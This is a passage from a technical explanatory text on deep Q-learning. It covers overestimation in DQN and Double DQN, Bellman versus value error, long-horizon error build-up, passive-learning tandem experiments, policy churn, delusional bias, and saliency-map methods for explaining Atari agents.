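Even so, Double DQN's estimates were much closer to its returns, and training was much more stable on Asterix and Wizard of Wor. The returns themselves were often higher too. Van Hasselt and colleagues had changed only the target and kept the settings that earlier work had chosen for DQN, which supports their view that overestimation was harming the agents. The table gives scores over 49 games, on the scale where random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%:

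| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starts, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Normal starts, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Starts from human play, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Starts from human play, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

In the second test, episodes began at 100 different points in a human expert's play, so the agent couldn't rely on a memorised sequence of moves. The tuned version used an interval three times as long between copies, which makes the two networks less alike. It also explored less and used one shared constant term for all the outputs, so the longer interval may explain only part of the gain.

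Results varied widely between games. With normal starts, Double DQN raised the score from 17% to 397% on Double Dunk and from 70% to 180% on Asterix, but lowered it from 63% to 21% on Centipede. It scored higher than DQN on 30 games and lower on 18, and both scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. DQN had overestimated on all 49 games, so reducing overestimation doesn't guarantee a better score.

### Deep Double Q-learning

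Double DQN borrows one idea from Double Q-learning, a method from 2010 that trains two separate tables of values. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, adapt more of the original method to neural networks. They train two Q-functions, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and keep an older copy of each. The target for the first is

y₁ = r + γ · Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ₁⁻); θ₂⁻)

The target for the second Q-function swaps the two sets of weights, so each Q-function learns from the other's values. The two Q-functions share hidden layers but have separate output layers, and each trains on its own random draws from the replay buffer. The agent acts on the average of their outputs.

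To measure overestimation, Nagarajan and colleagues let the agent play greedily except for one random action in a thousand. They average the outputs for the actions it takes and subtract the average return that follows. The returns use clipped rewards, as the training targets do. If an episode reaches the 30-minute limit, the program fills in the missing part of the return with the network's estimate for the last state. For over 98% of the steps in such an episode, discounting shrinks that estimate to less than 0.005.

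Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this average. If the outputs for moving right were 12 in "far" and 7 in "near", their average would be 9.5. The true returns of 9 and 10 have the same average, so the measured overestimation would be zero. The measure also leaves out the outputs for actions the agent doesn't take.

By this measure, Double DQN overestimated on all of the 57 Atari games except Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored nothing. Deep Double Q-learning still overestimated, but by less than Double DQN on 42 of the games. With five runs per game, it scored higher than Double DQN over the whole of training on 47 games. Its interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores, was 31% higher. At the end of training, it scored 19,617 on Seaquest, compared with 6,415 for Double DQN, but only 18,282 on H.E.R.O., compared with 27,156.

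The new method updates its weights half as often as Double DQN, which might by itself slow the growth of overestimation. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore doubled its number of updates on 11 games and still found less overestimation than with Double DQN. Halving Double DQN's updates didn't improve its scores.

They also made the two Q-functions more independent. With entirely separate networks, the values were often too low, and the interquartile mean was 23% above Double DQN's instead of 31%. Giving each of these networks its own replay buffer lowered the values further and made the scores much worse. A version that shared only the convolutional layers overestimated less than the main version and had about the same overall score. Reducing overestimation therefore doesn't always improve the scores, especially if the change also makes learning harder.

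### Which overestimates change the agent's actions

Overestimation changes the greedy action in a given state only if it is uneven enough across actions to make a different output the highest. The average overestimation doesn't show whether this happens, which may be one reason it predicts scores poorly. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which overestimation helped in some situations and hurt in others.

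Errors that are equal for every action in a state can still lead to bad choices if they differ between states. Suppose both outputs in "far" are 3 too high, at 11.1 and 12. The agent still moves right there. But the target for moving left from "near" is now 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, above the 10 for leaving. Once the output reaches that target, the agent turns back from "near" instead of leaving. Van Hasselt and colleagues warn about this effect, in which bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better than others.

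An error that is the same in every state also becomes uneven if the task has an end. Suppose all four corridor outputs are 3 too high. The target for leaving through the exit is still 10, because it contains no estimate, but the target for moving left from "near" does contain one and rises to 10.8. After one sweep, the greedy action in "near" is to turn back. Later sweeps correct this in a table, because no new error is added, but in a network, taking the maximum can add new overestimation at every update.

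### Why a small Bellman error does not show accurate values

Training loss can't replace playing games as a test of a network's accuracy, because the loss can be zero when the outputs are far from the real returns. Suppose the data for the corridor contain only the move from "far" to "near". The network's highest output in "near" is 100, for moving right, and its output for moving right from "far" is 90. The target for that move is 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the loss is zero, although the true values are 10 for "near" and 9 for "far". Any number C for "near" and 0.9C for "far" would fit just as well, because the data don't include the reward at the exit.

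The output equals its target, so the Bellman error on this move is zero. The *value error* is the difference between an output and the true return it should predict. It is 81 for moving right from "far" and 90 for moving right from "near".

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, examine how the two errors are related when a network estimates the values of a fixed policy. The target then uses the value of the policy's next action instead of the maximum, and

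Bellman error = value error − γ · (average value error at the next step)

The Bellman error is an especially poor way to detect widespread overestimation, because errors in the same direction largely cancel. If every output is 1 too high and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is only 0.01, except on transitions that end an episode. If each output is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, the value errors are just as large, but the average size of the Bellman error is about 1.

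This ambiguity remains even with a complete set of data. Fujimoto and colleagues show that with γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 along the policy's own path can correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

They tested two training methods on five simulated robots. One reduces the Bellman error directly by adjusting both the output and the target, as in Baird's residual gradient method. The other keeps its targets fixed for a while, as DQN does. The robots' movements involve no chance, so the problem with random next states that affects Baird's method didn't arise. The data came either from the policy whose values the network had to learn or from versions of it with added noise. In the results for the humanoid robot, the Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is a fraction of the average true value:

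| Noise in the data | Bellman error, direct method | Value error, direct method | Bellman error, fixed targets | Value error, fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

With the noisiest data, the direct method's Bellman error was thousands of times smaller than the fixed-target method's, but its value error was about six times larger. The data lacked many of the transitions that the policy would produce, so the direct method could fit the data with wrong values, as in the corridor example. With fixed targets, an update can't reduce the error by moving the target. The values then depend on how well the network generalises to the missing transitions while it is still learning.

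DQN's own loss is no better as a measure of accuracy. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the loss of the fixed-target method was no more closely related to value error than the Bellman error was. But when they compared only networks trained by the same method and measured both errors on the policy's own play, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated. These experiments evaluated fixed policies rather than training DQN agents, but the example with outputs of 100 and 90 uses DQN's own target.

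### How errors build up over long tasks

Even when the data are complete, small Bellman errors can add up to a large value error. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed policy in a deterministic task without discounting, the value error at any step is exactly the sum of the Bellman errors from that step to the end. In a corridor of 100 squares, if every output is 0.1 above its target, the output for the first square is 10 too high.

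If the errors are random in sign, they partly cancel, and the typical value error grows with the square root of the number of steps. In the same corridor, that error would be about 1. The overestimate from taking a maximum doesn't cancel this way, because a greedy agent picks the highest output at every step and so tends to pick outputs that are too high.

Discounting limits how much Bellman errors accumulate. With γ = 0.99, errors of 0.1 in the same direction add up to at most 10, however long the task is. Park (2025), in *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, suggests that this accumulation is why researchers almost never use discount factors above 0.999.

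Park's essay argues that current Q-learning methods don't scale well to tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions, even with more data and computing power. It attributes this mainly to bias in the targets, by which it means any error in the estimate for the next state, not just overestimation. In next-token prediction, by contrast, the target is a token from existing text, so the model's errors don't enter its targets.

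*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reports the supporting experiments. One task has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, and the correct action varies from state to state. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the end. The researchers trained one DQN with ordinary targets and another with 64-step targets, using data that covered the whole task.

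Both networks' outputs were about equally close to their targets, but the ordinary DQN's outputs were much further from the true values. Its errors were larger in states further from the end, and its performance fell faster as the row got longer. Larger networks, smaller step sizes and slower updates of the target network helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues say they can't rule out better results from some untested combination, such as a much larger network with a very low learning rate.

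They also tested four standard methods for learning from recorded data on four difficult simulated robot tasks. None solved every task, even with a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual amount. Adding multi-step targets to one method improved its results on many of the tasks. These methods differ from DQN in several ways, so the corridor-like experiment is more direct evidence about DQN.

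Multi-step targets help because they require fewer estimates between a state and the end of the task. In a related method that treats h actions in a row as a single choice, the accumulated error scales with 1/(1 − γʰ) instead of 1/(1 − γ) (*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, 2026). With γ = 0.99 and h = 5, the factor is about 20 instead of 100.

But poor recorded actions lower a multi-step target, and this bias doesn't average out because it is always in the same direction. Xu and colleagues propose extending a target past a recorded action only if the network values that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. On a version of the corridor-like task, they report lower value errors than with one-step or fixed multi-step targets. Most of their targets still cover only one or a few steps, so choosing which targets to extend seems to matter more than making them long. However, the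 choice can be wrong if the network's estimates rank the actions incorrectly.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) checks the outputs against recorded sequences. An action's optimal value can't be lower than the average return from taking that action, then following any fixed sequence of actions, then acting optimally. The method penalises outputs that violate this inequality. On the longest task in OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks, it succeeded 75.7% of the time, while training with one-step targets didn't solve any version of the task. If outcomes are partly random, a lucky sequence can have a higher return than the average, so the penalty introduces its own bias.

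Park (2025), in *RL without TD learning*, proposes to avoid the step-by-step chain of estimates altogether, with a divide-and-conquer method for long tasks.

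## How acting greedily changes what the network learns

A DQN's outputs determine the agent's actions, and so determine which transitions the network later trains on. That training then changes the outputs. An image classifier, by contrast, trains on the same pictures whatever it outputs.

This loop corrects some outputs far more often than others. A trained agent in the corridor that makes no random moves goes right from both "far" and "near", so its buffer soon contains only those two transitions. The outputs for moving left should be 8.1, but the buffer has no data that would correct them if they were 2 or 8.9. Their values depend on how the updates for moving right change the shared weights.

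If such a change raises the output for moving left from "near" to 10.8, the agent turns back and records a transition whose target is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Training then lowers the output until the agent leaves through the exit again. An output that is too low may go uncorrected, because the agent may not try that move. Suppose a second exit, with a reward of 5, replaces the wall to the left of "far", and the output for the exit worth 10 is only 4. From "near", the agent goes left twice and collects a return of 4.5. The network's outputs for those two moves can be correct, at 4.5 and 5, and the agent still won't discover the reward of 10 unless it moves right from "near" by chance.

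Random actions provide these discoveries, but only a few in any given situation. In a game with 18 actions and ε = 0.01, random picks add only about 560 examples of each action to a buffer of a million transitions, and those examples have to cover every situation in the game.

### The tandem experiment

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tests how much a network depends on choosing its own data by training agents in pairs. The design follows a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled the movements of two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one chose where to go. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

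Each pair consisted of two Double DQN agents with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The active agent played the game and filled the replay buffer. The passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order. It played only in tests and didn't learn from them.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive agents generally failed to learn to play well from data that was enough for their partners. Pong was an exception. Ostrovski and colleagues point out that it has only three actions and that a wrong move does no lasting harm in many of its states.

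The two networks tended to agree on the values of the actions the active agent took, but agreed less on the values of other actions. After 100 million steps, their greedy actions differed in more than 75% of the states the active agent visited, averaged over the 57 games. In about 12 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew during training.

### Why the passive agents failed

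Bootstrapping could have explained the passive network's poor scores, because a passive network that overestimates an action puts the excess into its own targets. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the active network's targets. It no longer overestimated values compared with the active network, but its scores improved only a little. Bootstrapping had therefore made the errors larger but was not their main cause.

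Changing the data had more effect. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's, although the active agent played worse in games that need precise control. Making the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one made no substantial difference. This randomness doesn't add examples of the actions that the active agent avoids. Giving the passive agent a larger buffer mostly delayed its decline.

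The most direct test of the loop was to train the passive agent partly on its own games. When these made up 10% to 20% of its training data, the gap shrank considerably, and when they made up half, the gap disappeared.

In another version, the *forked tandem*, the researchers trained a single agent and then copied it. One copy stopped learning and kept playing to produce data, while the other trained on that data. The learning copy therefore started with the same policy that produced its data, but its scores still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

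This can happen in the corridor. Suppose both copies start with the correct outputs in "near", 8.1 for left and 10 for right. The frozen copy moves right in nearly all the data, and the learning copy's updates for those moves also shift its output for moving left. If that output drifts above 10, the learning copy will turn back in a test. The frozen copy will still leave through the exit, so the buffer will receive hardly any data that could correct the error.

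The collapse also happened without the maximum in the target. Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the forked experiment with SARSA, and again with plain regression on the returns the frozen agent obtained. Both methods estimated the values of common actions well but sometimes overestimated those of rare actions, and an agent that acted on these estimates did as badly as before.

More updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so its poor performance wasn't due to too little training. On a set of small control tasks, wider networks narrowed the gap between the two agents and deeper ones tended to widen it. In Atari, the passive agent matched the active agent when they shared every layer except the last and the passive agent trained only its own last layer. Ostrovski and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the failure comes from a deep network generalising wrongly to actions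 that are rare in the data.

They also conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data unless something else restrains the network. This goes beyond what their experiments show. They note that agents in earlier work learned well from a fixed record of 200 million transitions, and suggest that the results differed because their own buffers held only one million.

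### How often the greedy action changes

Even when an agent generates its own data, its greedy actions change very quickly during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared networks one update apart on states from the replay buffer. They measured how often the action with the highest output changed, which they call *policy churn*. In Double DQN agents on 15 Atari games, one update on 32 transitions changed the greedy action in about 9% of states. For R2D2, a larger agent with memory and a different training set-up, the figure was about 6%.

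A typical agent makes about ten million updates, so if each update changes the greedy action in 10% of states, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. Schaul and colleagues found that a network learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its answer for an average picture only about ten times during its whole training. They also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000 updates, but their measurements showed that it takes only one.

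Much of this change doesn't improve the agent's play. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed at every update after the agent's scores had levelled off at arguably perfect play. An agent can still play well despite these changes because the choice of action has little effect in many states, such as when a character is already falling, and because several routes can lead to the same place.

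Interchangeable actions don't account for most of the churn, however. When the researchers checked which actions replaced which, most swaps were not between equivalent ones. Advantage learning, which widens the action gaps, reduced churn substantially, so small gaps do contribute.

Schaul and colleagues then used the forked design to test other possible causes of churn. Churn stayed high when the data came from a frozen policy, and also when the targets were observed returns instead of bootstrapped estimates. It dropped sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. They attribute churn to noisy updates combined with a network in which every update can affect all states and actions. This would also partly explain the forked tandem's collapse, since a network that changes this much at each update needs continual correction from its own play.

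### Churn as a form of exploration

If the greedy action keeps changing, an agent can try different actions without making any random moves. Schaul and colleagues tested this by training Double DQN in four ways. After an initial period of random exploration, ε was either kept at 0.01 or set to zero, and the agent acted with either the current network or the target network, which changes only once every 120,000 frames.

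| Random actions | Network used for acting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Current | Baseline |
| None | Current | Good performance in many games |
| 1% | Target | Lower performance in some games |
| None | Target | Collapse in most games |

Each setting had three runs per game, and the effects varied between games. The results suggest that churn can replace random actions in many games once training is under way. Churn can change the agent's choices over several steps in a row, whereas a random action usually lasts for one step, and the next greedy action may undo it. Churn also probably favours actions with estimated values close to the highest, which helps where some actions are deadly but may leave the agent stuck if the action it needs has a low estimated value.

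Exploration needs much less churn than DQN produces. Agents that acted with a separate copy of the network, refreshed about every 1,000 updates, kept most of the exploration benefit. Agents trained with advantage learning also explored successfully with ε = 0, despite their lower churn.

Reducing churn may therefore help learning without removing useful exploration. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, look at changes in the values as well as in the greedy actions. An update on one batch shifts the outputs for other states. Those shifts can change the greedy actions there and enter later targets, so one unintended change leads to more. To limit this, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

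loss + λ · average of ( Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, a; θ_prev) )²

where θ_prev are the weights before the latest update, and the average covers a separate batch of transitions. The penalty discourages changes to outputs that the current batch gives no reason to change. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari-like games, it reduced churn and clearly improved Double DQN's scores over six runs per game, most of all on Asterix and Seaquest.

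Tang and Berseth also tried the penalty on methods that learn from fixed data, where new play can't correct mistakes. For IQL, which trains a separate policy, penalising changes in the values raised the score on one maze task from 54 to 72 but made almost no difference on the hardest maze. They also found churn in PPO, so it isn't limited to agents that act on the highest output. They describe a 2023 method by Kapturowski and colleagues that makes behaviour more robust by adding a second set of outputs to the value network and training it to imitate the ε-greedy policy.

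### How training can settle on a bad policy

An agent can reach a good policy despite churn, but the data loop can also keep it at a bad one, even when its values are exact for every state it visits. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show this with a task that has a single choice. From state A, the agent can go left through B and D for a total reward of 0, or right through C and E for a total reward of 2. There is no discounting and the first step gives no reward, so the agent chooses by comparing the stored values of B and C.

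The program has too little memory to store every value separately. It stores one number for B and E together, and one for C and D together. At each round, it fits these numbers to the path the agent currently follows, and the agent then chooses again. Three versions of the task differ only in where the rewards fall along the paths:

| True values of B, D | True values of C, E | Stored for B and C after the left path | Stored for B and C after the right path | Outcome |
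|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Switches path every round |
| 0, −1 | 2, −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Keeps the path it starts with |
| 0, −1 | 2, 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends on the left path |

In the last row, an agent on the right path learns the correct values of C and E, 2 and 3. But B and E share a stored value, so B's value also becomes 3 and the agent switches to the left path. It then learns the correct values of B and D, 0 and −1. C and D also share a stored value, so C's value drops to −1 and the agent stays on the left path. The agent ends up with the worse of the two policies, even though its values are correct for every state it visits.

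Young and Sutton then trained small DQNs on similar tasks, with 30 runs of each. The input was a single number that fell in a different range for each state, so no two states looked the same to the network. With four hidden units, the networks reached good performance on all three tasks, although very slowly on the last. With two hidden units, they couldn't represent all the values separately:

- On the switching task, the outputs for the two actions converged to nearly the same value, and the policy kept oscillating, which lowered the return.
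- On the task where either path can persist, many runs first approached the worse policy, but every run eventually reached the better one.
- On the last task, most runs ended at the worse policy, and 7 of the 30 oscillated.

The escapes in the second case weaken the analogy between the simple calculation and a real DQN. Young and Sutton say they can't tell whether DQN can generally leave such a policy or whether the escapes were specific to their network and task.

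### One starting point with three outcomes

The small networks failed when they lacked the capacity to represent all the values. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, show that being able to represent Q* exactly isn't enough either. Their example has two states, two actions, and only two adjustable weights:

Q(s, a) = w₁ · Q*(s, a) + w₂ · x(s, a)

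where x is a fixed list of four numbers. Setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0 gives Q*. The training used a replay buffer and a target network, as in DQN, but this linear formula replaced the neural network.

Three runs started from the same weights, for which the greedy policy was already optimal, and differed only in their random draws. One run converged to Q*, another converged to a worse policy, and the third ended up oscillating between two worse policies.

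Gopalan and Thoppe explain the result by dividing all possible pairs of weights into four regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the agent's behaviour is fixed, apart from its random actions, and the average update pulls the weights towards one point. If that point lies inside the region, training can stop there even if the policy is poor. If it lies in another region, the weights cross the border, the behaviour changes, and the pull changes direction. If the updates on both sides of a border pull the weights back to it, the weights can settle while the greedy policy keeps switching.

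The published numbers show why the agent stays with the worse policy, which takes the second action in both states. From the second state, that policy has a return of about −0.55, compared with 1.91 for the optimal policy. The network's outputs there are about −0.56 for the first action and 0.46 for the second. The target for the first action is about 0.50, so if its output reached the target, the agent would switch to the optimal policy. But the agent takes the first action there only by chance, and such moves make up less than 2% of its training examples. The other examples adjust the same two weights and keep the first action's output low.

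In another two-state example from the same paper, training always converges to the worst of the four deterministic policies. Storing the values in a table, as Watkins's Q-learning does, avoids these failures.

### Targets that assume incompatible choices

The maximum in the target also creates a problem because it assumes the best action at every later step. The network may be able to make each of those actions greedy individually, but there may be no single setting of the weights that makes them all greedy at once. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) call the resulting error *delusional bias* in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

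The example has four states in a row and no discounting. The action "continue" moves the agent to the next state in the first three states and brings a reward of 2 in the fourth. The action "stop" ends the episode, except in the first state, where it brings a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to the fourth state. Always continuing is best, with a return of 2.

The outputs again depend on two weights. The output for continuing is 0.8w₁ in the second state and −w₁ in the third, and the output for stopping is 0 in both. The agent therefore continues from the second state only if w₁ is positive, and from the third only if w₁ is negative. It can't do both, so it can't get a return of 2. The best achievable policy stops in the first state and continues if it lands in the fourth, which gives a return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

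Q-learning doesn't find this policy. A high output for continuing in the third state requires a negative w₁, but that high output also produces a high target for continuing in the second state. Moving the second state's output towards that target pushes w₁ up, which lowers the output in the third state. These conflicting updates leave w₁ at about −0.235 and w₂ at about 0.279. In the fourth state, the output for continuing is also −w₁, or about 0.235, and the output for stopping is w₂, or about 0.279. The agent therefore stops there, misses the reward of 2 and gets a return of 0.3.

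This error occurs even when every reward and transition is known exactly, unlike overestimation caused by noise. Lu and colleagues remove it by storing several values for each action, along with the later choices that each value assumes. Their method discards any value whose assumed choices no single setting of the weights can produce. On a 4 × 4 grid with four randomly generated features for each action, ordinary methods found a policy with a return of zero in 9 of 10 trials, while the corrected methods came close to the optimum.

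The correction is hard to apply to a DQN because the number of stored values can grow quickly, and checking whether a single neural network can produce a given set of choices together is computationally intractable in general. Lu and colleagues propose approximations that require less computation, such as making the choices consistent only within each batch.

### What the small examples imply for Atari agents

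These examples prove that Q-learning with limited weights can fail in ways that more data won't fix. They don't show how often this happens in a large network, and DQN's results on dozens of Atari games are evidence that such failures often don't prevent good play. Gopalan and Thoppe argue that failures in such a simple setting cast doubt on more complicated networks. But with only two weights, every update moves all four outputs in a fixed proportion, while a network with 1.7 million weights has far more freedom to correct one output without making another worse.

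Young and Sutton make a similar point about capacity, noting that an Atari game typically occupies 2 to 4 kilobytes, while an agent with a million weights takes up about 4,000 kilobytes. The comparison is rough, since a program of a few kilobytes can produce an enormous number of different screens. Young and Sutton expect the problem to matter more as researchers apply these methods to worlds much larger than the network.

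Lu and colleagues argue that any network of fixed size has some combination of choices it can't make. This is true of an Atari network too, but the bias does damage only if training builds its targets on such combinations. Lu and colleagues leave measuring how common this is in practice to future work.

The tandem experiments are the strongest evidence at full scale because they used standard Atari networks that could demonstrably represent a good policy. Those networks lost the policy when they trained on another agent's play, but kept up with their partners when half the data came from their own play. DQN's Atari results were therefore achieved by agents that could act on their mistakes while they were still learning.

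## Explaining a single decision from the outputs

A trained agent in "far" moves right because its output for right is 9 and its output for left is 8.1. Explaining that decision requires explaining the difference of 0.9. Both outputs are high because the exit is close, but that doesn't explain why the agent prefers right to left. If the ε-greedy rule picked the action at random, the outputs don't explain the choice.

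Suppose the corridor also has a lamp and a sign. When the lamp is on, the agent's next move brings a bonus of 5 whichever way it goes. The sign shows which end has the exit. To measure what each contributes, one can cover it in the network's input and read the outputs again. With the lamp on, the outputs in "far" might be:

| Input | Output for left | Output for right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
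| Nothing covered | 13.1 | 14 | 0.9 |
| Lamp covered | 8.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Sign covered | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0 |

The agent moves right because of the sign, which accounts for the whole difference between the two outputs. The lamp raises both outputs equally, so the agent moves right with or without it. An explanation of the output for right alone would still rank the lamp as ten times more important than the sign, because covering the lamp lowers that output by 5 and covering the sign lowers it by only 0.5.

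A *contrastive explanation* is an account of why an agent took one action instead of another, so it needs a stated alternative. In a game with 18 actions, each choice can be compared with 17 alternatives, and the reason "up" is better than "down" may be unrelated to the reason it is better than "fire".

### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Many saliency maps come from the same kind of test, repeated across the whole screen. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one small patch at a time, because covering it with a solid block would add edges that weren't in the game. The program then runs the network on the altered frame and gives the patch a score:

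saliency = ½ · Σₐ ( output for a before − output for a after )²

The agents in that work used A3C, not a DQN. A3C is a policy-based method whose network has one set of outputs for choosing actions and a separate output for the value of the state, so the researchers could draw one map for the choice and another for the value. A DQN has no separate outputs for the two. When applied to the corridor's outputs, the formula gives the lamp a score of 25 and the sign about 0.2, because it adds up the changes in all outputs, including changes that cancel when one compares the actions.

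Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on agents with a weakness they had built in. They marked the top of each frame with pixels that gave away an expert agent's most probable action, then trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents had random pixels in the same place. All agents scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. In all three games, the maps showed which agents relied on the hints.

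The maps also helped non-experts. Of 31 students who watched both kinds of agent play Breakout, 35.5% judged the control agent's strategy to be more robust before seeing the maps, and 58.1% did afterwards. This is good evidence that a map can reveal reliance on a part of the screen that should be irrelevant, but the experiment didn't test whether a map can explain why one action scored higher than another.

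### Isolating the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the lamp problem with a chess position. The program Stockfish moves a white bishop to a square where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight it.

Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), first turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax. Let s be the original input, s′ the altered one and â the action the agent chose. The first quantity is the fall in that action's share:

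Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If an alteration shifts all Q-values by the same amount, Δp is zero. The second quantity measures how much the alteration rearranges the other actions. The program leaves out â, calculates new shares for the rest, and computes D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the shares after the alteration from those before it. D is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. The score combines both quantities:

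K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A feature scores highly only if Δp and K are both high. In the corridor, the lamp scores 0. Covering the sign lowers the share for right from 71% to 50%, so Δp is 0.21. Only one other action is available, so covering the sign can't change how the remaining share is divided, and K is 1. These values give the sign a score of 0.35.

Like any softmax of Q-values, this score depends on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards were a tenth as large, the sign's score would be only 0.04.

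The factor K can also lower the score of a feature that explains the choice. Suppose the agent in "far" can also wait, and a warning marks a trap on the left. The outputs are 9 for right, 8.1 for waiting and 0 for left, and covering the warning raises the output for left to 10. Without the warning, the agent would go left, so the warning explains why it goes right instead. SARFA gives the warning a score of 0.20, but the score would be 0.64 if K were 1. K is lower because the warning affects the other two actions unequally, which SARFA counts as a sign that the warning is irrelevant to moving right.

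Puri and colleagues tested their maps on forty chess players of intermediate to strong club level. Each tried to solve fifteen puzzles, some with a map of the correct move and some without. The table includes a 2018 method by Rahul Iyer and colleagues, which scores a piece by how much removing it lowers the Q-value of the chosen move.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
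|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Change in all outputs | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Fall in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

SARFA's maps helped the players, but they did worse with the other two kinds than with no map. The paper's text describes the Q-value maps as marginally better than none, which its own figures contradict. In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's ranking of the pieces matched their choices with a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Removing an unimportant piece from each position left this score unchanged.

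Both tests compare the maps with human chess knowledge. A map that highlights the pieces behind a correct move is a useful hint even if the program found the move in some other way. Stockfish also searches ahead with a hand-designed evaluation, so we can infer little about a Q-network from these results. The method's designers acknowledge further limits. It can't show that an empty square matters, because it only removes things. It can create impossible positions, such as Pong without a paddle. It also alters one feature at a time, so it can miss features that matter only in combination.

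### Testing the maps on DQNs

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods for making saliency maps on DQNs trained to play four games. They first checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. Starting from the output layer, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time, and redrew the map after each step. If a map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned in those weights. Most methods passed, but the maps introduced by Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer's weights were randomized. They depended much more on that layer when Huber and colleagues measured only the change in the chosen action's output instead of adding up the changes in all the outputs.

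The second check tested whether the highlighted pixels affect the outputs. The program hides the whole screen and uncovers it a little at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the output for the chosen action should recover early, giving a large area under its curve. Huber and colleagues ran this check twice, once with the Q-value of the chosen action and once with its advantage. The table gives average areas over 1,000 states per game, with hidden pixels made black. "Occlusion" slides a patch of one colour across the screen and measures the fall in the chosen action's Q-value.

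| Game | Q-value: occlusion | Q-value: SARFA | Q-value: random map | Advantage: occlusion | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

In every game, occlusion was better than SARFA at finding what supports the Q-value, and SARFA was better at finding what supports the advantage. The areas varied a lot between states, and on Breakout a third method, LIME, did better than both on these measures. None of the SARFA maps that the researchers inspected highlighted the displayed score, although maps from the other methods regularly did. The score gives a lot of information about how well a game is going but little about what to do next. Consistent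 with this, it affected the value stream in the dueling network for Enduro.

When the program hid pixels with random noise instead of black, all methods did poorly on the advantage, and random maps beat every one of them on Frostbite and Space Invaders. Occlusion and SARFA recovered in most games when the researchers also changed how these methods disturb the screen, using grey patches for occlusion and blurring for SARFA. But with those settings, both methods did about as badly as random maps in the test with black pixels. A saliency map therefore shows how a network responds to one kind of disturbance, and a different kind can give a different map.

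### Altering the game to test a claim

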